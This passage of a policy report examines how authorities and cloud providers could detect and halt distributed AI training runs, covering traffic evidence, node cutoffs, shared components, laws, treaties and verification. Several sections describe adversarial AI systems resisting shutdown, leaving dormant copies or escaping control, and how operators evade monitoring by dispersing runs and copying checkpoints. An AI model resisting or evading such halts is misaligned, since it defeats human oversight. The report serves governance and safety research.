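Uploads are stronger evidence. Each node sent a 2-gigabyte update about 68 times a day, and Cloudflare recorded when each one arrived. If a rented server had sent that much data at the same times for several days, the match would be very unlikely to be a coincidence. The GPU provider could have checked this without decrypting anything, but it would have needed the arrival times from Cloudflare.

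A company that splits a private run among several providers doesn't publish a list of accounts, so the identifier has to come from the company's records, an employee or a machine that investigators have already found. Rahman doubted that finding a machine would be enough to prove its role. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says that the owner of such a machine could deny doing anything forbidden, but that inspections might turn up evidence linking it to other machines. Its simulations suggest that a secret frontier run would need tens of thousands of nodes under the rules MIRI proposes. Technicians would have to visit every site, and any of them could report the run.

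Investigators with the legal power to read what is on the machine can use the model itself as evidence. The replicas in a DiLoCo run drift apart only between exchanges, so copies from two providers would be almost the same, unlike models trained separately from different random weights. Investigators could compare the weights on a Covenant-72B node with the checkpoints that Covenant AI published during training. A match would show where the weights came from, but the customer might only have downloaded them rather than helped train them.

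### Nodes in people's homes

If a volunteer owns the GPUs, no cloud company can examine them. The only company involved may be the internet provider, which knows the subscriber's name and address, the amount and timing of the traffic, and the IP addresses at the other end. It has no readings from the chips and no invoice listing them, so it can't use any of the classifiers described above.

The speed of the traffic might not attract attention. Rahman calculates that a node of a large DiLoCo run could need less than 40 megabits per second (Mb/s), while the average US household connection offers 310 Mb/s for downloads and 57 Mb/s for uploads. A steady 40 Mb/s would add up to about 430 gigabytes a day, which is more unusual, but online backups and video cameras can also send data around the clock. Rahman concludes that researchers do not yet know whether anyone can detect training from internet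 traffic at all, and he expects the problem to favor those trying to hide it.

An internet provider, too, could do much more with an identifier. Every contributor to Pluralis-8B had to contact the Authorizer to join and then kept exchanging data with the routing programs. A provider that knew these programs' addresses could have listed the subscribers who connected to them, without measuring power use or recognizing training steps. If a run had no fixed address for participants to contact, the provider would first need the address of at least one participant.

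## What cutting off one provider would achieve

A provider that has identified which of its machines are part of a run can disconnect them within minutes. The effect on the rest of the run depends on whether each node holds the whole model or only part of it, and on whether the provider also hosts something that all the other nodes need.

| Run | What a node held | If one node vanished | What the whole run depended on | Who controlled that |
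|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Full model and optimizer state | The others averaged without it | Master store and private network | Presumably Prime Intellect |
| Covenant-72B | Full model and optimizer state | Another participant could take its place in the next round | Storage accounts, leading validator, blockchain | Cloudflare, the validator's operator, Bittensor |
| Decoupled DiLoCo tests | Full model and optimizer state | The synchronizer gave it a weight of zero | Synchronizer and Pathways | Google |
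| Pluralis-8B, contributor | One of seven stages | Other nodes at that stage took over its work | Authorizer, first and last stages, averaging nodes | Pluralis |
| INTELLECT-2, contributor | Full model, without optimizer state | Fewer answers arrived | Training cluster and orchestrator | Prime Intellect |

All of these runs would have continued after losing one ordinary node. In four of the five, a single company seems to have controlled every essential part and could have stopped the run on its own. Covenant-72B was the only run whose essential parts were divided among several owners.

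### The delay when every node has a full copy

Take a run with equal nodes, each holding a full replica, and a provider that hosts a fraction f of them. Once the provider disconnects its nodes, the others do only 1 − f of the usual work per day. If nobody replaces the missing nodes:

new time remaining = old time remaining / (1 − f)

Covenant-72B took about 90 days, with at most 20 nodes contributing to a round. For a run of 20 nodes that is halfway through its 90 days, the formula gives:

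| Nodes lost | Remaining time grows by a factor of | Days left, instead of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 47 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 60 |
| 10 | 2 | 90 |
| 15 | 4 | 180 |
| 19 | 20 | 900 |

Losing 5 of the 20 nodes adds a third to the remaining time, and losing 10 doubles it. A provider with one or two nodes can hardly slow the run. The delay is shorter the later the provider acts, because losing nodes lengthens only the time that is left. With ten days to go, losing five nodes adds a little over three days.

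If the nodes differ in speed, f is the provider's share of the computing power, not of the machines. The formula also assumes that the operator still trains on the same amount of text. Covenant-72B's developers kept the amount of text the same when too few nodes joined, which lengthened their schedule by 450 rounds, or almost a week. An operator in a hurry could instead stop early and accept a somewhat weaker model.

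Disconnecting a node destroys very little finished work. Cutting off a Covenant-72B node would have lost at most 20 minutes of its training, plus the unsent changes in its error-feedback buffer. Losing many nodes at once can destroy more work if it disrupts the training itself, as when INTELLECT-1 lost 4 of its 12 nodes and the team went back to a checkpoint.

### Replacements and restarts

The formula applies if the operator does nothing, but most operators would look for new machines. If replacements for all the missing nodes arrive after d days, the run is delayed by f × d days in total. For example, if 5 of 20 nodes are missing for two days, the run finishes half a day late.

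In Covenant-72B, a participant who was already training could fill a gap in the next round. Replacing five nodes this way would have limited the delay to about five minutes. But fewer than five good replacements were probably waiting at any given moment, because the validator seems to have rejected many of the spare updates. The other replacements would have had to come from new participants attracted by the payments.

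An operator can make up lost time by adding nodes later. In experiments reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, temporary extra nodes shortened a run without making the model worse. So an operator who lost a quarter of the nodes for eight days could finish on schedule by running a quarter more nodes than the original number for the next eight days.

Rent would do little to stop the operator from replacing the lost servers, because it no longer has to pay the provider that cut it off. At the $50 an hour that Cruz gives for a server with eight B200s, five replacements cost $6,000 a day, roughly what the operator was paying before. The operator would still have to cover any difference in price, lose any rent it had paid in advance and set up the new machines. Scarcity is a bigger obstacle. Five servers are easy to find, but an operator that lost tens of thousands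 of the newest chips might wait a long time for others.

If every node holds a full replica of the model, permanently ending the run requires putting every replica and checkpoint out of the operator's reach. With only one of 20 nodes remaining, the run would take 900 days instead of 45, which is practically a halt. But that node would still have all the weights and AdamW averages, and copying them to 19 new machines would restore the original run with the loss of about one round of training.

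### When each node holds only some of the layers

If all the nodes that hold a particular stage of a pipeline belong to one provider, that provider can interrupt the run by disconnecting those few machines, because the run then loses part of the model. An operator can guard against this by keeping several copies of each stage in different places.

As an illustration, consider a model with 8 stages and 4 copies of each, on 32 machines. Assume that each machine independently has a chance f of being at a particular provider. All four copies of a given stage are there with probability f⁴, so the chance that the provider holds every copy of at least one stage is:

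P = 1 − (1 − f⁴)⁸

If the provider has half the machines, f⁴ is 1/16 and P is 1 − (15/16)⁸, or about 40 percent. If it has a quarter of them, f⁴ is 1/256 and P is about 3 percent. In these calculations, the provider's number of machines varies by chance. If the operator assigns the stages at random and the provider has exactly 16 of the 32 machines, P is 37 percent. If it has exactly 8, P is 1.6 percent.

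The layout makes an enormous difference:

| Layout | Machines | Provider has a quarter | Provider has half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 stages, 4 copies each | 32 | 3% | 40% |
| 8 stages, 8 copies each | 64 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 32 stages, 2 copies each | 64 | 87% | More than 99.9% |

The last row has the layout of the 64-GPU test by Ramasinghe and colleagues. Dividing the same model into 8 stages would make the run far harder to interrupt, but each machine would have to hold four layers instead of one. A design that lets people take part with small GPUs therefore makes it easier for one provider to break the pipeline, unless the operator adds many more copies.

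The assumption of independent placement is hard to defend if the operator expects a provider to cut it off, because the operator could place the four copies of every stage with four different providers. Each provider would then have a quarter of the machines, but none could remove a stage alone. Pluralis-8B was closer to the opposite extreme, since only Pluralis ran the first and last stages.

A pipeline that loses machines need not stop for long. As long as at least one copy of a stage survives, a routing program like SWARM's can send that stage's work to it. If a stage drops from four copies to one, the whole run may slow to a quarter of its speed until nodes from other stages move over. The machines then share the work evenly again, and the delay is about the same as for full replicas.

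If no running node has a copy of a stage, another node can load the missing layers from a checkpoint. For Pluralis-8B, one stage with its AdamW averages is about 15 gigabytes, which takes ten minutes to download at 200 megabits per second. Without a checkpoint, the operator would have to train those layers again. The 40 percent is therefore the chance of an interruption, and is the chance of serious damage only if the operator has not saved the model regularly.

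### Components that every node needs

The provider with the best chance of immediately halting a run may not host any of its GPUs. For example, every update in the Covenant-72B run passed through Cloudflare's storage service, though Cloudflare did none of the training.

| Shared component | Effect of losing it | What a replacement takes |
|---|---|---|
| Master store (INTELLECT-1) | Nodes lose track of each other, and exchanges probably fail | An ordinary server, and a way to tell the nodes its address |
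| Authorizer (Pluralis-8B) | New nodes can't join | An ordinary server and the admission software |
| Synchronizer (Decoupled DiLoCo) | Nodes keep training, but their copies drift apart | An ordinary server with enough memory, and a recent checkpoint |
| Update storage (Covenant-72B) | Nodes can't combine their work | Accounts at another company and changes to the software |
| Leading validator (Covenant-72B) | Nodes don't know which updates to apply | GPUs, a copy of the model and the participants' agreement |
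| Blockchain (Covenant-72B) | Registration and payment stop | Another way to register and pay people |
| Training cluster (INTELLECT-2) | The model stops learning | Enough GPUs to train it, and a recent checkpoint |
| Download site | New nodes can't get the model there | Any surviving copy |

Most of these components are easy to replace because they handle small amounts of data or need no GPUs. Cloudflare could have interrupted Covenant-72B by closing the active participants' accounts. But each participant's update was only 2 gigabytes per round, and many other companies sell online storage, so a determined team could probably have switched providers within days. INTELLECT-2's training cluster is the clearest exception, because replacing it would take powerful GPUs with fast connections between them.

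To be a good point at which to stop a run, a shared component must also be in constant use. *Covenant-72B* explains that nodes downloaded their training text ahead of time and replaced used portions in the background, so they could have trained for a while after losing access to the text. Losing the validator would have affected the next round. Google divides its synchronizer into as many parts as there are nodes, and each part keeps running if its node is lost. A provider that disconnects a node therefore leaves the synchronizer intact unless it also hosts the synchronizer.

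A blockchain is harder to switch off than an ordinary server because many computers run it. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains that the company's Psyche network coordinates training through the Solana blockchain, and calls this "censorship-resistant." This protects the coordination from being shut down by a single hosting company. Someone can still control who joins a run, and Psyche's Consilience run admitted only approved participants.

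Payments are another way to put pressure on a run that uses a blockchain. When Covenant AI left Bittensor, its founder accused Jacob Steeves, the network's co-founder, of suspending payments to its projects. Steeves denied this a day later, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he could not suspend payments and had only sold some of his tokens in Covenant's three projects, which he said weren't running. He said the sales amounted to less than 1 percent of what he had invested in the founder's teams. Such sales affect a project's payments under rules that apply to every holder. Steeves did not respond to the claim that he controls the network's upgrades.

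If Steeves is right, Bittensor has no way to cut off a project's payments, or at least he has none himself. But a large investor could lower what participants earn by selling the project's tokens. That is a slow and uncertain way to stop a run, and it would not stop participants who are willing to train for free.

The network survived the departure. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*, an enthusiastic account, reports that Steeves rebuilt Covenant's former project within four days. But the rebuilt project, Teutonic, has so far finished only a much smaller model than Covenant's. A new organizer can therefore restore a network quickly without restoring its ability to train models as large as before.

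CrowdGPT, a volunteer project that trains a small language model, may be an example of a more ordinary failure. Its server reportedly crashed under demand in December 2026, but the project's model card, CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, predates the reported crash and can't confirm it. The card describes what people would need to start over without the original server. The code is public, and the project has published the model's starting weights with checksums for detecting altered copies. Anyone can also regenerate these weights, because the software uses a fixed random seed, 42.

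These starting weights are random, so a stranger could use them to repeat CrowdGPT's run from the beginning but not to continue it. Continuing it would require a recent copy of the trained weights. The model has about 658 million parameters, so a copy at 16 bits per parameter is only 1.3 gigabytes, and participants' computers might well have one. If the server crashed or its provider shut it down, such a project would end only if nobody had kept a copy or nobody cared enough to set up a new server.

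The fully peer-to-peer network that Kryś and colleagues describe would have none of these central components. A provider could remove only the nodes on its own machines, so the calculations for replicas and pipelines would capture the full effect of a cutoff.

### Evidence, and the risk of warning the operator

A provider that can't halt a run may still be able to help others halt it. A 15-day delay gives authorities that much more time to reach the other providers. Authorities may also be able to use the disconnected machines to find out where those providers are.

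How the provider disconnects the machines affects what investigators can recover from them. If it switches off the power or clears a machine for the next customer, it destroys everything that exists only in memory. If it cuts the network connection and leaves the machine running, the weights, the software's settings and the addresses it contacted remain. Those addresses would lead to the master store and the other nodes in INTELLECT-1, to other participants' storage accounts in Covenant-72B and to the routing programs in Pluralis-8B. Investigators with the legal power to read the addresses could take them to the next provider.

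The main risk of cutting off one provider is alerting the operator. INTELLECT-1's software removed a node after six seconds without a signal. One missing node looks like a hardware fault, but if every node at one provider disappears in the same minute, the operator can guess why. Copying Covenant-72B's weights and AdamW averages somewhere safer would take about 12 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The operator would probably also look for replacements at companies less likely to cooperate with the authorities, which would make the next attempt harder.

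It can therefore be better for a provider to wait before disconnecting a node. A day's delay lets a 90-day run advance by about 1 percent. In one day, a provider hosting one Covenant-72B node could have recorded 68 rounds of traffic and the addresses the node communicated with. Several providers could then have disconnected their nodes at the same moment, before the operator could move anything. The operator would still have kept any checkpoint already stored elsewhere.

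This argument for waiting applies only to training. If people or automated agents are already using the model to do harm, a day's delay can matter far more than 1 percent of a training run.

### Copies already in use

Stopping a model's training does not stop the model from working. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training, inference and post-training (further training of an existing model) as separate abilities a government might need. It notes that if dangerous systems already exist, measures aimed at training become less relevant and authorities have to concentrate on inference.

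A copy of the model can run without the rest of the training run, because it doesn't need to exchange anything with other replicas. If Covenant-72B's nodes had all lost contact with each other, up to 20 machines in the current round would still have had a complete model and enough computing power to run it. Anyone else with suitable hardware who had downloaded a published checkpoint could also have run the model.

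INTELLECT-2's contributors could also have kept using the last version of the model they had downloaded, but a Pluralis-8B contributor could not, because each had only one stage of that model.

Halting a run late also leaves an almost finished model. The final phase of Covenant-72B's training raised its MMLU score by less than five points, so stopping the run just before that phase would have left a working model.

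Removing half the nodes halves the speed of training, which may be worthwhile, but removing half the running copies of a trained model may achieve nothing, since one copy may be enough to plan an attack or break into a computer network. Partial isolation helps more if the harm depends on running many copies at once, because the operator then needs a lot of hardware and a large provider can take much of it away.

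A provider that wants to stop a customer from both training and running a model has to look for both activities on its machines, because the customer may use a different account for each. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacles to monitoring or restricting activity at the level of a data center, but they judge that consumer hardware lacks even working prototypes for this. They also list models that can run only on particular chips as a possible safeguard. This would make stolen copies much less useful, but they judge it to be at the same early stage of development.

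### Cooperative, hostile and absent operators

An operator who cooperates can halt all the nodes, lock the checkpoints and stop the copies in use, which no single provider can do. PCWPlus' *Egy komoly incidens után az OpenAI úgy döntött* reports, for example, that after its incident in September 2026, OpenAI suspended the training and testing of its most powerful models and any use of them with external tools. A provider could still help in such a case. OpenAI's automatic shutdown had failed, and if the attempt to stop the run by hand had failed too, the company could have asked whoever controlled the hardware to cut the power.

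The most detailed plans for a less cooperative situation concern AI systems that nobody controls anymore. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, automated systems might interact too fast for people to intervene, and the problem ends once something breaks the connection between them. The paper recommends circuit breakers, which are switches set up in advance that act automatically, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. In an adversarial case, an AI works against the people trying to stop it, and the paper recommends a planned series of increasingly drastic steps.

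Gruetzemacher describes three levels of response to an adversarial AI. The mildest includes isolating particular systems. The second includes shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power, with countries acting together. At the third, governments would shut down electricity and factories and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Cutting off one provider's nodes is closest to the first level, so it would be a first step in Gruetzemacher's plan.

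He also distinguishes containing a system from eliminating it. If authorities only contain an adversarial AI and then lift the restrictions, they could face the same problem again, because the AI may have left dormant copies on other devices. A training run can similarly resume from an off-site checkpoint, even if the AI did not plan for it.

Gruetzemacher's two categories describe the AI, but how much a provider can achieve depends on a similar difference between operators. If a run continues only because its operator's own controls have failed, action by one provider or the loss of one shared component may be enough to stop it. A hostile operator will replace nodes, move checkpoints and set up new coordinators. Each step that a provider takes alone gives that operator time to respond, so several providers acting at once would achieve much more than the same actions spread over a week.

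A run whose operator has disappeared falls somewhere between these cases. Nobody would be there to answer a request to stop the run, or to repair a broken coordinator or find new storage. Cutting off a shared component could therefore work better than it would against a hostile operator. Removing ordinary nodes might achieve less, because the software could keep accepting and paying new participants without supervision. Participants who wanted the run to continue could also take over the missing operator's work.

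Finding out which kind of operator is involved, or whether there is one, may take time. In the exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack. They found they needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. They did not learn that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control until about a week had passed in the game. A run on Covenant-72B's schedule would complete more than 470 rounds in a week.

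In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined much more extreme measures against an AI that has already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools to fight the rogue system. He chose options that one actor could in principle carry out alone and quickly.

Even an internet shutdown would affect some training designs much more than others. A pipeline spread over several sites would stop almost immediately. The nodes of a DiLoCo run would lose contact with each other, but each could keep training its own copy of the model if it had power and training text. With power alone, it could still run that copy.

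## Laws and agreements that reach across providers and borders

Stopping a run spread over several providers usually requires someone with authority over all of them or over the operator. Few laws on advanced AI give anyone that authority. Most only set what developers must report, based on amounts of computation. Legislators can use either the total computation behind a model or the capacity of a single cluster. When every large run occupied a single building, both measures covered much the same projects.

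### Total compute and cluster size

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, wherever the chips were. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and must also assess the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing them.

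California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also counts total training compute, but its threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Developers whose training exceeds it must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models and a separate test for clusters. Companies had to report any cluster in a single data center that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second and whose machines were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. About 50,000 H100s running at 8-bit precision would reach that computing capacity.

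A run the size of Grok 4 shows the difference. It would take about 100,000 H100s for 100 days, and the developer could put them in one data center or divide them equally among ten:

| Test | Threshold | One site | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP in total | 50 times the threshold | 50 times the threshold |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations in total | 5 times the threshold | 5 times the threshold |
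| Order 14110, cluster test (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations per second at one site | Twice the threshold | Each site at a fifth of the threshold |

Dividing the run among ten providers gets around the cluster test but doesn't change the total compute. Each provider sees only a tenth of that total, so the authorities depend on the developer to report it.

A decentralized run may not have an obvious developer. SB 53 applies to a person who trained a model, or started its training, and used or intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. In a network like the one that trained Covenant-72B, each participant does a small part of the run's computation. Covenant AI organized that run, so it would be the natural candidate for developer, but a network without such a company might have no candidate.

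So far the question is theoretical, because Covenant-72B used only about a twentieth of the EU threshold. The rules have a more immediate gap for small runs that start from a strong published model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The training that produced Covenant-72B's chat version used little more than 1 percent of the original compute.

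### Do thresholds still work?

Dean Ball, a policy writer, doubts that compute thresholds can last. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written shortly after California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, he argued that a fixed threshold will cover more and more small companies as computation gets cheaper. But if legislators raise the threshold, it could miss capable models, because developers also learn to do more with the same computation. Ball notes that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release.

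Ball argues that if cloud companies must check only customers above a certain size, anyone who wants to avoid the check will know how small to make each piece of a decentralized run. He thought three or four pieces might be enough.

This last argument is strong against rules that apply to a single cluster or customer account, but weaker against the AI Act and SB 53, because dividing a run makes its total compute easier to hide without reducing it. Ball also acknowledged that nobody knew whether a run could span data centers with different owners or different kinds of chips. INTELLECT-1 and Google's tests with mixed chips have since shown that both are possible, though neither has been shown at frontier scale.

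Ball's point about efficiency applies to every threshold. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked the more basic question of whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute. Ball concluded that governments should assume they don't control AI and prepare society for it instead. That may be good advice for ordinary regulation, but it doesn't help anyone who has to stop a particular run within days.

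Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain effective. They argue that low-communication training changes how developers can arrange their chips but doesn't reduce the number they need. Export controls apply when chips are sold or shipped, before anyone can divide a run among them. They suggest extending these controls to the networking equipment inside servers and to the speed of a chip's memory, which would target training more precisely.

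### A rule that adds up linked data centers

Since 2009, the Commerce Department had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Until recently, a Chinese company that US export controls barred from buying certain chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

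A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a license is now required to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the companies' ultimate parent is based there.

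The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per value. For an H100:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule measures capacity, as the cluster test in Order 14110 did, but a company can't avoid it simply by spreading that capacity over several connected buildings.

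It is less clear whether data centers count as linked if they belong to different companies and only a customer's training software connects them. The definition seems to better fit one operator with several sites. A provider also has to know about the relevant use, and one that hosts a single node may not know about the others. Morrison Foerster calls aggregation a key issue for companies to raise in their comments on the rule, which are due by January 19, 2027.

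### Customer identification

Regulators could connect accounts at different providers more easily if the providers knew who their customers were. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making US cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The companies would need a written identification program, similar to the checks banks perform, and would have to report foreign customers who might be training large models that could help with cyberattacks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). The proposal also covered foreign resellers of US cloud services (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024).

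The department doesn't appear to have finalized the rule. The AGORA database of AI laws lists it as not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. According to CNAS, such identity checks were still voluntary as of 2026.

The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis. It rested on a 2021 order about cyberattacks and on parts of Order 14110, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. The 2021 order could still support the identity checks, but the duty to report AI training came from Order 14110, which Trump revoked.

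The November 2026 rule brings back a small part of the idea by requiring data centers to investigate whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control their customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). A provider could discover that a Chinese company is behind a rented cluster, but it wouldn't learn from this check that an American and a German customer are working on the same model.

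### Who can order a provider to disconnect a customer?

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 lets an authority order a cloud company to suspend a customer's training. The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. But the cloud company isn't the developer, and the Act largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. These powers are therefore better suited to a model already on the market than to one still in training.

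SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, came much closer. It would have required companies that operate large clusters to be able to promptly shut down everything a customer was using to train or run a covered model. The duty would have applied only to customers renting enough capacity to train such a model, which would have left out many small nodes.

The 2024 customer-identification proposal included a way to cut off some customers. National Law Review reports that it would have let the Commerce Department prohibit or restrict access to US cloud services for particular foreign persons or for people in particular countries. Most other possibilities come from general laws that legislators wrote for other dangers:

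| Law | What it allows | Why it may not fit |
|---|---|---|
| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president can forbid US companies to deal with foreign persons during a declared emergency | The threat has to come at least substantially from abroad, and there must be a foreign interest in the transaction |
| US Communications Act, section 706 | The president can close facilities for wire communication in a war or under threat of war | Congress had telephone and telegraph networks in mind |
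| US court orders | Police can seize servers used in a crime | Training a model isn't usually a crime |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers can make temporary emergency regulations that prohibit activities or take over property | The emergency must threaten serious damage |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Authorities can restrict network communications in a region during a major emergency | It targets a region's network, not one customer |

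Sanctions are probably the most practical of these against a foreign operator, because they can take effect on the day the government announces them. They don't suit a run by Americans on American machines. For such a run, the government might have to rely on the provider's willingness to act under its own contract, which usually lets it suspend a customer for dangerous or illegal use.

### Reaching providers abroad

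A government can reach a foreign data center through an order to its owner. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power are all American, and US law can bind them even when their machines are abroad. But the host government might forbid them to comply, as the EU does with some US sanctions.

Authorities may also be able to reach foreign nodes through the parts of a run that all nodes share. Covenant-72B's updates, for example, all passed through Cloudflare, an American company. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US courts can also make American providers hand over data stored abroad. That data could help investigators find the remaining nodes, but the Act doesn't let them shut anything down.

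The United States still has some influence through the chips even if neither the owner nor any shared service is American. Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data center that starts providing significant computing power to a company from a restricted country needs a US license, even if it acquired the chips for another purpose. Data centers that already did so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions and tighter limits on chip exports.

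These measures put pressure on providers over months, but they don't force a disconnection within the hour. A data center that already has its chips can keep using them if it doesn't care about future deliveries.

For everyone else, one government has to ask another. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The published statements don't define an incident. Before the summit, officials had discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The channel could carry a request to disconnect particular machines, but neither country has publicly promised to act on such a request.

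### A treaty that limits training

Governments could agree in advance on their obligations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a draft of such a treaty, written at MIRI. It would halt, possibly for decades, progress toward AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate compliance checks.

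The treaty combines a limit on each model's total compute with a limit on clusters:

| Training compute | Rule | Runs that would fall here |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Marin's planned 535-billion-parameter model |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B, Pluralis-8B |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | Free | Node0, the early run of Orion-100B |

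The prohibition is strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training each of two published models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took four or five times the permitted amount of compute.

To enforce these limits, governments would ban any concentration of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so ordinary computer owners would have nothing to register. A Covenant-72B node with eight B200s is about as fast as 18 H100s, so it would have had to move into a monitored facility. A cluster at the 16-H100 limit, running at 30 percent of its maximum speed, would need more than three years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

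Rahman warns that developers could still arrange dispersed hardware in ways that escape registration and monitoring, so regulations also have to include a means of finding training runs on that hardware.

Under the draft treaty, governments would track new chips from the few companies that make them. They would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, power consumption, tips from insiders and inspections of suspicious sites. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the registered chips to check that nobody was using them for prohibited training. Later, tamper-resistant features in the chips could do some of this checking.

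Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, and they give a numerical reason. Historically, the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen to a third every year. If that continued, something that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² after n years, where:

3ⁿ = 100, so n ≈ 4.2

In a little over four years, runs that need no approval could produce models that the treaty prohibits today. Better training methods would also make the same number of scattered chips more useful. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which would make a ban on it easier to check. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

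The treaty is designed more for prevention than for emergencies. Scher and colleagues write that once somebody has trained a dangerous system, governments also need more invasive controls on running models. Their registry would still be useful then, because it would show where the large clusters are and whom to call.

### Six ways to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examined how rival countries could check each other's compliance without exposing their models, data or code. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and described six approaches, which they call layers:

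| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs traces of its work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that a country may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters help estimate how much computing took place, and secure chips repeat parts of the declared work | Needs new sensors and trusted clusters for the analysis |
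| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries can't easily verify the findings |

The sensor method resembles an audit. If the power readings at a data center suggest 10²³ operations in a month, but the declared jobs account for only 8 × 10²², the owner has to explain the other fifth. Rerunning small parts of the declared jobs shows whether the declarations are true.

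Baker and colleagues argue that any one layer could verify compliance alone if fully developed, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses. For example, if each of the six layers independently missed half of all violations, only 1 in 64 violations would escape all six.

But a dispersed run may weaken several layers at once. Inspectors can't attach taps or sensors to machines they don't know about, or collect logs from their chips. If only the three layers that rely on people remain, the same calculation gives one miss in eight. Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers and "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" as a separate task. Their analysis covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, so Covenant-72B would have been too small for it.

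They also warn that owners could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve the remaining problems. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements about AI Development* (2026) similarly argues that indirect methods are hard to secure against cheating as distributed training improves. It recommends early work on secure chips.

### Measures that don't depend on one provider

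*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by whether they need a suspected country's permission, rules about hardware, or little or no access. It is also useful to sort measures involving providers by how much cooperation they need. Four could work even if a provider knows nothing about the rest of a run or doesn't want to help.

A **chip registry** would record each chip's owner and location when it is sold and again at every resale. A provider could hide a customer's identity but couldn't remove its own chips from the manufacturer's records. In an emergency, an authority could use the registry to contact every registered owner, including those that investigators haven't connected with the run, though the registry wouldn't show what the chips are doing.

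**Location checks** would show whether chips are still where the registry puts them. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. At five millionths of a second per kilometer of optical fiber, an answer after 10 milliseconds means:

maximum distance = (0.010 / 2) / 0.000005 = 1,000 km

A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away but never closer. The location check fails if somebody extracts the key, and a chip that doesn't respond could be anywhere. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to find the chips in person first. They also point out that owners could refuse to install the necessary software.

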